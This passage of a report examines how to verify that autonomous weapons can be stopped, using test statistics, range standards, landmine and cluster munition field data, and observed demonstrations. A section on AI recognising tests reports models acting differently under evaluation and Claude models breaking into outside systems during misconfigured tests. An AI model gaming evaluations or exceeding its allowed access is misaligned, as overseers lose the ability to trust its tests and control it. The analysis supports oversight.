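A single failure lengthens the test considerably. The observer now has to count the ways in which a poor system could have got through with either no failures or one:

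*R*ⁿ + *nR*ⁿ⁻¹(1 − *R*) ≤ 1 − *C*

Allowing for one failure raises the number of trials needed to show a reliability of 0.99 at 95% confidence from 299 to 473. The same method can be extended to the invented munition's two failures. An observer who heard only about its 308 successes would conclude that it was at least 99% reliable. Including the two failures lowers that figure to about 98%. Counting only the 120 orders sent under jamming, the condition in which an enemy would want the weapon to operate, lowers it to about 95%.

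Even a stop mechanism with a true reliability of 0.999 has about a 26% chance of failing at least once in 299 trials. After a failure, its owner will be tempted to blame a loose cable, discard the series and start again. But a mechanism with a reliability of only 0.99, given ten attempts, has about a 40% chance of completing at least one series of 299 trials without a failure. The owner could publish only that series, and everything in the report would be true. A report should therefore include abandoned series, and it is more convincing if the state announced the number of trials in advance.

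### From one weapon to a thousand

A reliability of 0.999 applies to a single weapon. If a state sends a stop order to 1,000 such weapons and they fail independently, the probability that at least one does not stop is 1 − 0.999¹⁰⁰⁰, or about 63%. As with scattered mines and submunitions, people on the ground care about how many weapons are still dangerous, which may not be clear from a percentage.

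To cut the chance of at least one failure among the 1,000 to 5%, each weapon would need a reliability of about 0.99995. Showing this at 95% confidence would take roughly 58,400 trials without a failure, and no state is likely to attempt that many with any but the smallest weapons. The risk of a failure is lower in small groups. In the border crisis with forty drones still in the air, the chance that at least one ignores the order is about 4% if each has a reliability of 0.999, and 33% if each has 0.99. A minister would do better to promise the neighbour that "nearly all" of the drones will stop, and to offer help in shooting down any that don't.

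Real weapons don't fail independently. They may run the same software, use the same frequency and face the same jammer. In the extreme case, a single shared defect causes all the failures. A reliability of 0.999 then means there is a 1 in 1,000 chance that all 1,000 weapons fail to stop, and otherwise they all stop. The average number that fail to stop is one, the same as if they failed independently. But one stray munition and a thousand are very different problems for a neighbour deciding whether to put its forces on alert, and it can't tell from the reliability figure which to expect.

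### How test ranges get to 0.999

The Range Commanders Council sets a reliability goal of at least 0.999 at 95% confidence for flight termination systems. The Code of Federal Regulations (2011) had the same figure for American civil launches. To demonstrate this reliability by full trials alone, a developer would have to bring down 2,995 vehicles without a failure.

Ranges don't ask for this. The Council normally treats the goal as met when the developer complies with the standard, which combines design rules, component tests and a check of the whole system before flight. The developer must also supply an analysis that predicts the system's reliability from its parts, including the effects of storage, transport and handling.

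The component tests yield more information per trial because they are harsher than the flight. Engineers put every unit meant for flight through acceptance tests that cover the expected conditions, except that for parts that work only once, such as detonators, they fire a sample from the batch instead. A few units then go through harsher qualification tests and may not be flown afterwards. These tests typically involve three times as many hot and cold cycles as the acceptance tests, over a wider temperature range. A detonator has to work after a 1.8-metre drop onto a steel plate, and a charge meant to cut open a fuel tank has to cut through one and a half times the thickness of the tank's metal. A part that passes these tests is likely to cope with an ordinary flight, but calculating a percentage requires further assumptions.

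Before the flight, engineers test the whole chain on the vehicle's own batteries, with a simulator in place of each detonator. This lets them check, without losing the missile, that an order would have destroyed it.

Duplication reduces the number of trials further. A range system generally has two channels, either of which can end the flight, each with its own power supply and cables. If the channels are identical and fail independently, the system fails only when both do. A system failure rate of one in 1,000 then allows each channel to fail about one time in 32:

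(1 − *r*)² = 0.001, so *r* ≈ 0.968

By the formula for clean records, showing this at 95% confidence takes 94 successful trials of one channel, instead of 2,995 trials of the complete system.

The reduction in trials disappears if something can disable both channels at once. A shared defect that disabled both in one flight out of 500 would be enough to miss the goal, and it would have about an 83% chance of never appearing in 94 trials. The standard therefore calls for engineers to keep the duplicate components physically apart, on opposite sides of the vehicle if possible, and to mount them at different angles where feasible. It also requires an analysis of every failure that could by itself stop the system from working, and prohibits software faults that would disable both channels.

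The resulting 0.999 is a prediction derived from parts and design rules, not from a count of 2,995 successful stops, though it may still be a good one. A state that used the same approach for its autonomous weapons would have a respectable engineering case, but an outsider reading "99.9% reliable" should ask whether the figure comes from counting or from analysis. If it comes from analysis, the outsider should look hardest at the assumption that failures are independent.

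### The enemy chooses the conditions

Range engineers plan for heat, cold, vibration, shock, salt, dust and fungus. They estimate the worst conditions the vehicle will meet and add a margin. They also check that the termination system works while other equipment is transmitting. The minimum list of sources for that check includes the range's own radars and radios, the vehicle's transmitters, support equipment and stray emissions from electronics, but not a hostile jammer.

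The statistics apply only to conditions like those in the trials. Assuming similar conditions is reasonable on a range, where factors such as the weather don't depend on what was tested, but an enemy will look for gaps in the test report.

A jammer that moves closer can quickly use up a radio link's comfortable margin. The Range Commanders Council requires a signal at least 12 decibels above the minimum the receiver needs, which is about sixteen times the power. Suppose a weapon's link had a margin of that size against a jammer 40 kilometres away. In open air, the jammer's power at the receiver is inversely proportional to the square of its distance, so moving it to within 10 kilometres would use up the entire margin.

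Jamming is only one possibility. Davidovic and Regan point out in *AI-Enabled Weapons and Just Preparation for War* that adversaries can distort the information an AI receives, and that testers can never fully reproduce the unpredictable conditions of war. They add that each new environment may require new tests, although it is hard to tell when an environment counts as new. A weapon tested over farmland in summer may later be used over the same fields under snow. Its operators may not notice that it has left the conditions it was built for, so nobody would send the stop order.

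Testing every combination of conditions soon becomes impractical. Three kinds of terrain, three levels of jamming and two seasons make eighteen combinations, and showing a reliability of 0.99 in each would take 5,382 trials in total without a failure. A more practical approach is to give a team from outside the programme a jammer, let it choose how to interfere, and report how many stops it prevented. The result won't measure reliability, because the team will deliberately target weak spots. But if the team was competent and had time to learn, the result is better evidence of whether the system could be stopped in war than a much longer series of tests in which the manufacturer chose the conditions.

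For a weapon that disarms itself when it loses contact, the important trials are those that test its timer. The Range Commanders Council accepts that such a fail-safe can justify less rigorous requirements for some other parts. The drawback is that the fail-safe occasionally destroys a missile unnecessarily.

### Each update starts a new record

If engineers change the code that receives or carries out stop orders, a strict statistical approach resets the number of trials to zero. A state that issued a new version of that code every month and wanted to show a reliability of 0.99 each time would need 3,588 clean trials a year.

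Ranges also automatically cancel a flight termination system's approval if its design is changed without authorisation. Someone independent of the developers has to check safety software before approval, and again after any modification. If an onboard computer decides when to end the flight, engineers who reload it must repeat the test of the whole system, unless they are only loading last-minute data such as wind speeds. Even an unchanged part may need requalifying if production moves to another factory or stops for more than three years.

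These rules suit rockets, whose designs change slowly. A combat drone's software may change because the enemy changed its jammer last week, and a unit that waits for 299 trials will lose drones in the meantime. Some armed forces will understandably skip the trials.

Engineers can ease the conflict by keeping the stop software separate from everything else. The Range Commanders Council allows developers to divide the software into partitions, so that a fault in one can't spread to the others. The partition that controls termination has to meet all the safety requirements, while one that only monitors the processor's temperature, for example, doesn't have to meet any. Without partitions, all of the onboard termination software counts as safety-critical. If a weapon's software were divided this way, a unit could update target recognition every week and leave the stop software unchanged for a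 year. Earlier trials of the stop software would keep most of their value, though somebody would still have to run a shorter series to check that the updated target recognition didn't interfere with it.

A report should list which kinds of changes the owner will make to the system without repeating the tests. An outsider learns little from a test of software version 4.2 if version 4.3 is already in the field and nobody outside the ministry knows what changed.

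### Simulated stops

A computer can simulate 2,995 stops overnight, but the formulas then give the reliability of the simulated weapon, which may differ from the real one's. If the model of the weapon, the radio and the landscape leaves out a hill that blocks the signal, a million simulated orders will all get through.

Range engineers use simulation heavily, but in a way that limits this danger. To test an onboard computer that decides for itself when to end a flight, they feed position data from a simulated flight into the real computer, installed as it will fly, and check that it triggers termination when it should and at no other time. They also check predictions about the flight against measurements. The Range Commanders Council wants vibration data from at least three flights. Until engineers have data from three representative flights, they have to add a fixed allowance to their predictions,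 such as 11°C for temperature. A developer who wants to replace a test with analysis has to show that the condition being tested doesn't apply, that it does no harm, or that another test is at least as severe.

A state could test its own simulator the same way. It could use the simulator to predict the stopping times for fifty live flights before they took place, then publish the predictions beside the measurements. If the predictions matched the measurements, including on flights where the stop came late, the simulated results would deserve some weight. The report should still list simulated and live stops in separate columns.

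Human behavior is harder to simulate than radio equipment. Davidovic and Regan suggest that testers may have to try AI-enabled weapons with operators who have different kinds of training. Even then, an operator in a simulator knows that no one will be hurt if he hesitates, and he has probably been told to expect something to go wrong during the test.

### When the AI recognises the test

Some AI systems can also work out that they are being tested. If an AI carries out stop orders more reliably when it recognises a test, the trials show very little about whether it would stop outside tests. Running more trials doesn't help, because each one has the same fault.

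A machine doesn't need advanced AI to behave differently during a test. Volkswagen programmed diesel cars to detect the conditions of an official emissions test and to clean their exhaust properly only then. People designed those cars to cheat, but the concern with recent AI is that such behaviour could arise without anybody intending it.

The best evidence comes from language models, the AI systems behind chatbots and software agents. The American company Anthropic runs automated audits in which its models face invented situations, and uses tools that read a model's internal states for signs that it has recognised a test. The forum post *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026) collects the results the company published for Claude Mythos 5.2. In 43% of the audit transcripts, the readings linked awareness of a test to a concrete choice the model made. The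 figures for three earlier models were between 32% and 36%.

This doesn't mean that the model would have behaved badly in 43% of real cases. As cheema complains, Anthropic gave little or no estimate of how much the awareness changed the model's behaviour, or in which direction. The choice might have been trivial. But anyone judging a stop mechanism needs that estimate. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (August 2026) lists as a limitation that such awareness may be more common than the company believes. *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026), which the British government's AI Security Institute based on its tests of models before release, adds that several properties that make AI systems possible to monitor are weakening.

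A system can also mistake a real operation for a test. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes four cases in which Claude models broke into the systems of outside organisations during security tests. The models' instructions described a simulation without internet access, but a misconfiguration had connected them to the real internet. Similarly, an armed drone whose software treats exercises as harmless could do damage if someone loaded the exercise settings during a real operation. Reviewers can also overlook failures. Anthropic's first search, through roughly 141,000 transcripts, missed a set of records that contained the fourth incident. The reliability of a weapons test report that lists no failures likewise depends on how thoroughly someone looked for them.

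How much of this applies to a weapon depends on what controls it. A loitering munition that matches radar signals against a stored list cannot detect that it is being tested, and neither can a timer. The munition's software can still perform better on the test range than elsewhere, for example because engineers trained its image recognition on footage of that range. This problem is well known, and testing in unfamiliar places will usually expose it. The findings on language models are no reason to distrust such a weapon. They matter much more if a state uses a language model to plan attacks, direct a group of drones or watch other systems for signs of trouble. In the last case, the model is part of the stop mechanism because it has to raise the alarm.

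Even then, engineers can prevent the AI from interfering with a stop order. The Range Commanders Council specifies that the termination signal should go directly from the receiver to the devices that arm the explosive or other means of ending the flight. For remotely piloted vehicles with an autopilot, it also calls for a termination path that is separate from the ordinary control link and can't be overridden by it. If a weapon has a separate receiver and a switch that cuts power to its warhead and motor, the AI's judgment about whether it is in a test can't affect the stop, because the order never passes through the AI. Testers can then count the switch's successful stops in the ordinary way.

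The separate switch handles deactivation better than disengagement. Cutting the power brings a drone down, possibly onto a house, but turning it away from a bus and sending it back to its search depends on the software that was attacking the bus. An AI could also affect the result before anyone sends an order, by flying behind a ridge that blocks the signal or by misleading the operator about what it is about to do. Testers should therefore try the switch while the AI is flying a full mission, as well as on a bench. Their report should list the stops that the AI carried out separately from those that the switch forced, because an AI that recognises tests could inflate the first number much more easily than the second.

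## Weapons built to switch themselves off: stated reliability and the field record

Since the 1990s, governments that use landmines and cluster munitions have told critics that newer models become harmless by themselves. Old landmines can kill farmers decades after a war, so some armed forces bought mines that blow themselves up after a set time or stop working when a battery runs down. Cluster munitions are shells, rockets and bombs that scatter dozens or hundreds of bomblets, or submunitions. Bomblets that fail to explode, known as duds, are about as dangerous as mines, so some manufacturers added a device to destroy them seconds after landing. These weapons provide the closest thing to a field record for off switches, because outsiders could go to the battlefield afterwards and count the failures.

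### The mine rules of 1996

The United Nations' *Protocol II as Amended on 3 May 1996* (1996), usually called Amended Protocol II, contains the rules for mines and belongs to the same convention as the Geneva talks on autonomous weapons. Under its Technical Annex, no more than 10% of activated anti-personnel mines scattered by aircraft, rockets or artillery may fail to destroy themselves within 30 days. Each mine must also have a back-up that deactivates it when an essential part, such as a battery, permanently runs down. With both features together, no more than one activated mine in 1,000 may still work after 120 days. Hand-laid mines must meet the same limits unless they are in a marked, fenced and guarded area.

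The annex allows at most 100 mines out of 1,000 to survive the first 30 days. If that many do, the back-up has to disable at least 99 of them. If a mine's self-destruct device fails only 1% of the time, its back-up can fail one time in ten. The combined reliability in both cases is 0.999, the same level that American test ranges want from flight termination systems.

The Protocol's wording weakens these limits. States must have "designed and constructed" their mines to meet them, so a state whose mines did worse in the field could reply that the design was sound. The limits don't count mines that break on landing and never activate, though these still contain explosive. The Protocol sets no percentages for scattered anti-vehicle mines and only requires states to fit them with switch-off devices "to the extent feasible". States could also put off compliance for older anti-personnel mines for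 up to nine years after the Protocol took effect. Belarus invoked this clause in 2004, according to the Dutch Treaty Database.

The Protocol doesn't require outside tests or oblige a state to publish the results of its own. Under Article 13, the parties meet every year and circulate annual reports to one another beforehand. A report may cover the steps a state has taken to meet the technical requirements, but states report on "any of" six listed matters, so a government can fill its report with mine clearance and legislation. If one party doubts another, Article 14 provides for consultation. The routine has lasted. The United Nations' *CCW Amended Protocol II Database* holds reports going back to 2006, and the parties scheduled their 27th annual conference for November 2025.

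Article 9 is more useful than Article 13 for checking reliability, although it is meant to help with clearance. A state that scatters mines has to record how many it laid, where and when, and how long their self-destruct timers run. After the fighting, it must hand over the records for areas it no longer controls, with some exceptions while one side still occupies the other's territory. A clearance team that finds 40 working mines can then divide by the number laid to estimate the share that failed to self-destruct.

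### Six in a million

The United States has not joined the 1997 treaty that bans anti-personnel mines, and its main defence has been that its mines switch themselves off. When the first Trump administration loosened the rules on their use in January 2020, defence officials cited a 6 in 1 million chance that an American anti-personnel mine would still be active after its set period (The Washington Times, 2020). An official FAQ, reprinted by Army Recognition, added that the operational inventory contained no "persistent" mines, meaning mines that don't switch themselves off. These statements were meant for the press and the public, and readers can't tell from the figure alone how many mines the armed forces tested, or how.

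By the formula for clean records, showing a rate that low at 95% confidence would require testing about 500,000 mines and finding none still active at the end. The officials' figure more likely comes from multiplying two failure rates. If the self-destruct device and the back-up each failed independently about one time in 400, both would fail about six times in a million. This method is reasonable as long as no single cause disables both. That assumption is easier to accept for these mines than for most weapons, because the fuze needs electricity and a mine with a flat battery can't fire, whatever else has gone wrong.

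Critics responded by citing the 1991 Gulf War. FCNL's *Understanding Landmines*, from a Quaker lobby group in Washington, says that Congress's auditors at the General Accounting Office (GAO) found "smart" mines failing there 150 times as often as the Pentagon had reported. This doesn't by itself refute the officials' 2020 figure, which covers only active mines and so leaves out any that failed to blow themselves up but have a flat battery. A count of mines on the ground would include those, and a deminer who finds one still has to treat it as live.

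American policy has changed with almost every president. Barack Obama confined the use of anti-personnel mines to the Korean peninsula, Donald Trump lifted the restriction and Joe Biden restored it in 2022. In late 2024, Biden agreed to send such mines to Ukraine (Mutalov, 2024, *U.S. to Supply Landmines to Ukraine*). On 2 December 2025, Trump's defence secretary, Pete Hegseth, replaced the Biden rules with interim guidance from the Pentagon (Department of War, 2025). The guidance has no geographic limits and leaves approval to the officers who head the major commands. It requires every mine, whether scattered or laid by hand, to destroy itself within 30 days and to have a back-up in case that fails, which is stricter than the Protocol.

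The guidance also calls for a surveillance programme to check that the self-destruct and self-deactivation features of stored mines still work. An outsider would want this evidence, but the guidance does not provide for publishing it. Commanders who authorise the use of mines must notify the secretary, not Congress. Hegseth asked for a permanent policy within 90 days, or by early March 2026. The Pentagon does not appear to have published one, and the interim guidance applies until he signs one.

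The Army is also automating minelaying. In May 2026, a driverless version of its Volcano dispenser laid two minefields in Michigan without human assistance, according to *US Army tests autonomous mass mine-laying* (Sampson, 2026). It can lay 960 mines over 32 acres from one load. If all of them were anti-personnel mines, the Protocol would allow 96 that failed to self-destruct within 30 days and about one that still worked after 120 days. By the officials' figure, only about one such minefield in 170 would contain any active mines. A stop order could halt the truck, but shutting off the mines already laid would depend on their timers.

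### The M85: what governments said

Outsiders have compared the stated reliability of cluster munitions with counts in the field in much more detail. *M85* (King, Dullum and Østern, 2007) examines an Israeli bomblet that many governments regarded as the best of its kind. King was a former British bomb-disposal officer, and Dullum was the chief scientist of Norway's defence research establishment. Østern worked for Norwegian People's Aid, which clears mines and campaigned against cluster munitions. The Norwegian foreign ministry paid for the study while Norway was promoting a ban. The study was hardly neutral, but it gives its counts site by site, so sceptics can redo the arithmetic.

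The M85 bomblet weighs about 300 grams, and an artillery shell of the type fired in Lebanon carries 49. As the bomblet falls, a ribbon unscrews its striker, and its spin throws a small slide sideways, which arms the fuze. Arming also lights a slow-burning powder. If the bomblet doesn't explode on impact, the powder should detonate it 15 seconds after being lit.

In June 2003, soon after British guns had fired M85s around Basra in Iraq, a defence minister told Parliament that acceptance tests had confirmed a maximum failure rate of 2% (Hansard, *HC Deb 16 June 2003 vol 407 cc52-3W*). The ministry later said that commanders had been assuming a rate of 0.74%. Norway told a meeting in Geneva in 2004 that it accepted a failure rate of no more than 1% in any climate or terrain. The manufacturer wrote to an Australian Senate inquiry in 2007 that the "hazardous dud rate" was 0.06%.

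Norway became less confident after tests in 2005 found dud rates of 2.3% for British stocks and 2.04% for its own. The defence minister ordered a larger trial, and in 2006 the army fired 192 shells carrying 9,408 bomblets onto a mountain firing range fitted with acoustic and optical sensors. It found 104 duds, a rate of 1.11%.

### What the clearance teams counted

Israel fired cluster munitions into southern Lebanon during its 34-day war with Hezbollah in 2006. Most were older American types with no self-destruct device, but some were M85s. Israel did not release the number or the locations, so clearance teams could count the duds but had to estimate how many bomblets had landed.

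Searchers used shell debris, ribbons, detonation holes and farmers' accounts to establish how many shells had opened over a site, then multiplied by 49, the number of bomblets in each shell. An empty casing flies on beyond its bomblets and makes a distinct crater, while the base of the shell drops among or behind them. The searchers checked the surface, used detectors to a depth of 20 centimetres, and continued for 50 metres past the last object they found. King and colleagues analysed six M85 sites in detail, and three had enough evidence for a firm figure.

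| Site | Shells that opened normally | Bomblets | Duds | Failure rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Near Aytarun, east | At most 4 | At most 196 | 19 | At least 9.6% |
| Near Aytarun, south-east | 3 | 147 | 17 | 11.5% |
| Bafliyah | 1 | 49 | 6 | 12.2% |

At Bafliyah, three more shells had opened too low or hit the ground unopened, leaving another 43 duds. King and colleagues excluded these because they are weak evidence about the bomblet itself. They are still a hazard to the farmer who owns the field, and including them would raise the site's dud rate to 25%.

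Eight shells is a small sample, and it wasn't random. The sites were listed because someone had reported duds there, so the researchers would not have learned of a strike in which every bomblet exploded. After a quick visit to another site, a clearance group estimated a failure rate of 1.5–3%, though it expected a proper search to find more duds. The average for the whole war may therefore be lower than 10%, and King and colleagues did not set out to calculate one. Still, selection can hardly explain a rate so far above 1%. If bomblets failed independently 1% of the time, a shell would leave six or more duds only about once in 100,000 firings.

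Recollections from Iraq also suggest more duds than a 0.74% failure rate would predict. British guns fired 102,802 M85s there, which at that rate would have left about 760 duds. A Norwegian bomb-disposal expert remembered finding two to four per shell, which would mean between 4,000 and 8,000 in total. Nobody kept systematic records. *Out of Balance* (2011), by the British campaign group Article 36, criticises the British government for failing to collect such data when it could have, then dismissing other people's data as unproven.

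The M85 still failed less often than the older American bomblets. *NPA's reactions to the US transfer of cluster munitions to Ukraine*, from Norwegian People's Aid, estimates that the older bomblets have a failure rate of at least 20%. It is unclear how much of the improvement came from the self-destruct device and how much from better manufacture.

### Why the tests looked so good

The Norwegian trial of 9,408 bomblets mainly tested the impact fuze. Nearly every bomblet exploded when it landed on the flat, hard gravel, so the self-destruct device was rarely needed. According to the sensor data, the device caused 26 explosions. It must have failed in another nine bomblets, which had armed but not exploded. The trial therefore tested the device only 35 times, and it worked in 74% of those cases. Without the device, the failure rate would have been 1.38% instead of 1.11%.

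The remaining 95 duds had never armed. The powder lights only when the slide moves across, so anything that jams the slide disables both the impact fuze and the self-destruct device. The two also share a detonator. Because of these shared parts, multiplying their separate failure rates would understate the chance that both fail. In Lebanon, about half of the duds from normal shells had armed, which means both mechanisms had failed.

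Soft ground, mud and vegetation cushion the landing, so more bomblets depend on the self-destruct device to explode. If mud stopped the impact fuze from working in 10% of armed bomblets (an invented figure), a self-destruct device that works 74% of the time would still leave 2.6% of all armed bomblets unexploded. But soft ground can't explain the failures in Lebanon, where the ground was mostly hard and stony. King and colleagues describe conditions there as favourable, with professional gunners and properly stored ammunition.

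Delivery probably mattered more. In the Norwegian trial, the failure rate rose from 0.92% to 1.47% when the gunners used a stronger propellant charge, because the shell spins faster and the bomblets damage one another's fuzes on the way out. Some longer-barrelled guns, including Israeli ones, can fire an even stronger charge, though nobody outside the Israeli army knows which charge it used. King and colleagues doubt that age made much difference in well-kept stock, although the bomblets in Lebanon dated from 1990, were six or seven years older than the Norwegian ones, and powder delays are known to be sensitive to age. They don't say how much each cause contributed, and the rise from about 1% to about 10% is only partly explained.

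Official failure rates for the same weapon can differ even before they are compared with field data. For the American M77, a bomblet with no self-destruct device, Human Rights Watch's *Cluster Munition Questions and Answers* (2006) lists 5% from one Pentagon report, 16% from another and as much as 23% from the GAO. British tests gave 5–10%, depending largely on range and ground.

The most extreme claim results from a counting rule that treated a dud as "hazardous" only if it had armed. Under that rule, the Norwegian trial had nine failures instead of 104, a rate of about 0.1% instead of 1.11%. The rule makes sense only if unarmed duds are harmless. To test this, the Norwegian researchers put 93 unarmed M85s one by one into cement mixers to simulate rough handling and transport. They expected none to explode, but 18 did.

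### How the count reached the negotiators

These findings came out during talks on a cluster munitions treaty, which Norway had started in February 2007 and which included more than 90 states by the end of the year. Britain wanted to ban only bomblets without a fail-safe mechanism. Others proposed a maximum failure rate, such as 1%. In the separate Geneva talks, Germany suggested a 1% limit that would count only "dangerous" duds. King and colleagues objected that even if states agreed on a percentage, nobody could check who met it.

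The study came out months before the final negotiations in Dublin in May 2008. Norwegian People's Aid says the study informed the negotiations, and the resulting Convention on Cluster Munitions did not exempt bomblets merely because they had self-destruct devices. The organisation is describing its own influence, and other pressures were at work, but accepting the outcome was a sacrifice for some states. Cluster shells made up 40% of Norway's artillery ammunition. *Unacceptable Harm* (Borrie, 2009) records that France withdrew its own self-destructing bomblet, the "Ogre", in connection with signing.

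The convention does exempt a small class of munitions that have fewer than ten submunitions, where each submunition weighs more than four kilograms, can detect and attack a single target, and has electronic self-destruct and self-deactivation features. The negotiators thus accepted self-deactivation in weapons that find their own targets, in combination with small numbers and better aim. These submunitions are so expensive that, in King and colleagues' view, no state could afford to test enough of them to prove a low failure rate.

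### What carries over to AI weapons

The mine figures don't show how well a stop order works, because a simple battery timer needs neither an operator nor a radio link. A battery of known size must also run down eventually, which helps an AI weapon only with self-deactivation, and not always then. A loitering munition comes down when its battery runs out, but unless its fuze depends on the same battery, the warhead may still be live when someone finds it.

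The Norwegian figures apply better to drones. A manufacturer could truthfully report 9,408 drone flights without an accident, but if an operator needed to stop the drone on only 35 of them, the stop mechanism has had only 35 trials. A drone's flight computer can also be the equivalent of the M85's shared detonator. If the drone's timer and radio receiver both act through that computer, a computer crash disables both.

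Outsiders will find it much harder to repeat the Lebanese count for drones. Duds stay where they fall, and the researchers needed permission from Lebanon, not from Israel. A drone that fails to respond to a stop order leaves the same crater as one that nobody tried to stop. Outsiders could still count timer failures. A clearance team could collect drones that came down with live warheads and divide their number by the number launched, if the owner disclosed that figure or the wreckage allowed an estimate.

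Reassuring figures can also change how soldiers use a weapon. King and colleagues cite a Human Rights Watch finding that British forces took less care with the M85 in Iraq because they had heard that it rarely failed. An officer who believes he can recall forty drones may be more willing to launch them, and overstating the reliability of the recall would then do more harm than admitting that it is unknown.

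The difference between a timer and a stop order may soon matter for mines as well. The American interim guidance allows the services to buy area-denial systems that a commander can activate remotely when a threat appears and deactivate when it passes. Remote deactivation could end the danger in hours instead of 30 days, but it would also give the enemy a radio link to attack. The clause allowing these systems begins with "Notwithstanding the policy set forth above", and that policy includes the 30-day timer. If the services read this as permission to leave out the timer, a mine that never received its stop order could stay active as long as its power lasted.

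## Live demonstrations and joint exercises before allies and other observers

A weapons test can leave unexploded munitions for outsiders to count afterward, but a stop order leaves no such evidence. Outsiders who don't want to rely on the owner's test report therefore have to be present when someone sends the order.

A two-day visit might allow twenty test stops, which are too few to measure reliability well but usually enough to expose a gross exaggeration. Suppose a ministry has published a reliability of 0.99. If that figure is true, visitors will see three or more failures in twenty stops on only about one visit in 1,000, so three failures are a good reason to reject it. If the system really stops only 80% of the time, they will see at least three failures on about four visits in five. But if it stops 95% of the time, they will see that many on only about 8% of visits, so they will usually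 miss a modest exaggeration.

The calculation assumes that the twenty stops are a fair sample. They are not if the owner picks the moment, the scenario, the weapon and the software. This is why a pass in the observer's own test counted for so much more in the earlier Bayes' rule example.

Visitors can also misread what they see. CNAS's *Autonomy and International Stability* (2024) points out that autonomy is mostly a matter of software, so an autonomous weapon may look the same as a remotely piloted one. When a drone breaks off its attack during a demonstration, a pilot out of sight may have steered it away, or the range's own flight termination system, which weapons in service generally lack, may have brought it down.

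On a good visit, outsiders can sit behind the operator and time the whole sequence, from when a bus appears on the screen to when the drone turns away. A report on the equipment may leave this timing out.

### What the Vienna Document provides

European states have shown one another new weapons for decades under the Vienna Document, a set of confidence-building measures adopted in 1990 and last updated in 2011. It is politically binding on all 57 members of the Organization for Security and Co-operation in Europe (OSCE), including the United States and Russia. According to the OSCE, members' duties include exchanging information on their forces every year, giving advance notice of large exercises, and accepting up to three inspections of military sites per country each year.

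The first state to deploy a new type of major weapon in the area the document covers must arrange a demonstration for representatives of all the others within a year, and it decides on the programme. Since 2011, states have been allowed to hold the demonstration before they formally deploy the weapon, which the OSCE says can save money by letting them combine it with other events.

Separate rules require a state to invite observers once an exercise reaches 13,000 troops or 300 battle tanks, with lower thresholds for landings and parachute drops. Each country may send two observers. The host briefs them and lets them watch the forces in action, but can keep them out of restricted sites. They may bring binoculars and cameras if the host approves the equipment.

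Inspections give outsiders more choice, because the inspecting state picks the area and may give as little as 36 hours' notice, although the host can still close off sensitive points. But inspectors have no right to ask a crew to launch a drone and call it back. At a demonstration, outsiders see the weapon operate, but the host chooses the day and the programme. To test an off switch, outsiders would need to choose the time and place, as inspectors do, and also see the weapon operate, and the document never provides for both together.

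A demonstration in Germany in September 2018 shows how the system worked when relations were better. *US showcases its new weaponry for 28 countries including Russia* (Egnash, 2018) describes guests from 28 countries touring the Grafenwöhr training area. The US Army showed them a parked HIMARS rocket launcher, which many of them had never seen, and fired the gun of a new version of its Stryker armoured vehicle. The Russian delegation's colonel said working relations were very good as long as no politicians interfered.

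An American official called the event at Grafenwöhr a chance to show "what our equipment is capable of". Live demonstrations have developed around that purpose, and armies like to show weapons firing. Both weapons shown there had human crews, so observers did not need to see whether the weapons would stop.

*The Vienna Document 2011 and Military Applications of Artificial Intelligence* (Miotto, 2025) proposes extending the custom of live demonstrations to weapons that use AI. For example, a state might show how an armoured vehicle plans its own route, without handing over the software or its training data. Miotto thinks states would resist software inspections and also find the observation of exercises intrusive, but might be glad to show off their hardware.

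Miotto's demonstrations would need a different programme to provide any evidence about an off switch, because the proposal rests partly on the idea that a neighbour cares more about why a drone is patrolling its border than about whether the drone's software works. This is often true of a surveillance drone, but when an armed drone has gone astray, the neighbour cares very much whether the software works.

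The Vienna Document is unlikely to provide such demonstrations soon. It doesn't cover military AI or warships. According to the German Federal Foreign Office's *The Vienna Document on Confidence- and Security-Building Measures* (2025), Russia has blocked the regular updates since 2016 and rejected a modernisation package that Germany and 33 other states proposed in 2019. Russia stopped applying the document in 2022, at first citing the pandemic, and made the halt permanent in March. Armenia and Azerbaijan apply it only in part.

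Most of the other members continue these visits. In March 2025, Norwegian, Georgian and Bosnian officers visited an American rocket artillery unit during an exercise in northern Norway, according to a caption in *Vienna Document visitors observe U.S. Army MLRS battalion during exercise in Norway* (Paw, 2025). Graef (2025) treats drones as a new challenge for such measures and wants the OSCE to reconsider its rules on notifying and observing exercises. For now, the visits mostly reassure countries that were not very worried about each other, but they also keep some officers practised in hosting them.

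### Three trials, and whether anybody stopped anything

The best-known recent trial of military autonomy involved the X-62A, a two-seat F-16 that the US Air Force had modified so software could fly it. DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency, ran 21 test flights from Edwards Air Force Base in California between December 2022 and September 2023. By the end, an AI was flying the aircraft in mock dogfights against an F-16 with a human pilot. Safety pilots on board could switch the AI off, and DARPA announced in April 2024 that they had never needed to during the dogfights. The following month, Air Force Secretary Frank Kendall rode in the aircraft while the AI flew it, and invited journalists to the base.

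DARPA's 21 test flights were good evidence that the AI could fly, but almost no evidence that it could be switched off, because nobody needed the switch and it could have been broken without anyone finding out. DARPA didn't announce how often the pilots had taken over to test whether they could, or how long the handover took. A safety pilot is also much easier to trust than any stop mechanism a drone will carry, because he sits at the controls, where no hill or jammer can block him, and his own life is at stake. Over the 21 flights, the engineers changed more than 100,000 lines of flight-critical code, so an observer at one flight would have seen a version that was soon out of date.

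AUKUS, the defence partnership of Australia, Britain and the United States, held its first joint trial of AI and autonomy at Upavon in southern England in April 2023. Drones and ground vehicles from the three countries worked together to find and track military targets. The teams retrained their AI models while the drones were in the air and passed models from one country to another. In a later trial in Australia, they exposed robotic ground vehicles to jamming and laser attack. The observers were the allies' own soldiers, officials and contractors, who could see far more than observers invited under the Vienna Document.

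The governments' announcements of these trials covered whether the machines could find targets and keep operating under attack, but mentioned no stop orders. Participants may have tried some, since trial staff rarely run a robot vehicle without a way to halt it. However, outsiders learned only that the vehicles were hard to stop by jamming, which is useful to know about an ally's weapon but does little to show that the ally itself can stop it.

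The third case was an accident. According to *The Wall Street Journal*, more than a dozen uncrewed boats failed during a US Navy exercise off California in May 2025. They rejected incoming commands and went idle as a fail-safe, which left them where other vessels might hit them. The Navy had not invited outsiders to watch, and the public learned about the failure from a newspaper six months later.

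Of the three trials, this one is the most informative about switching off. It shows that the boats' self-deactivation could work outside a planned test, on many boats at once. It gives much less reason to trust stop orders, because a boat that is rejecting its operators' commands might also reject an order to stop. These operators were lucky that the boats' automatic response was to sit still. The trial also shows that stopping a weapon can create a new danger, which is a reason for observers to keep watching for some time after it has stopped.

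### Letting the observers run the test

A demonstration designed to persuade sceptics would take more decisions out of the owner's hands. It might go like this:
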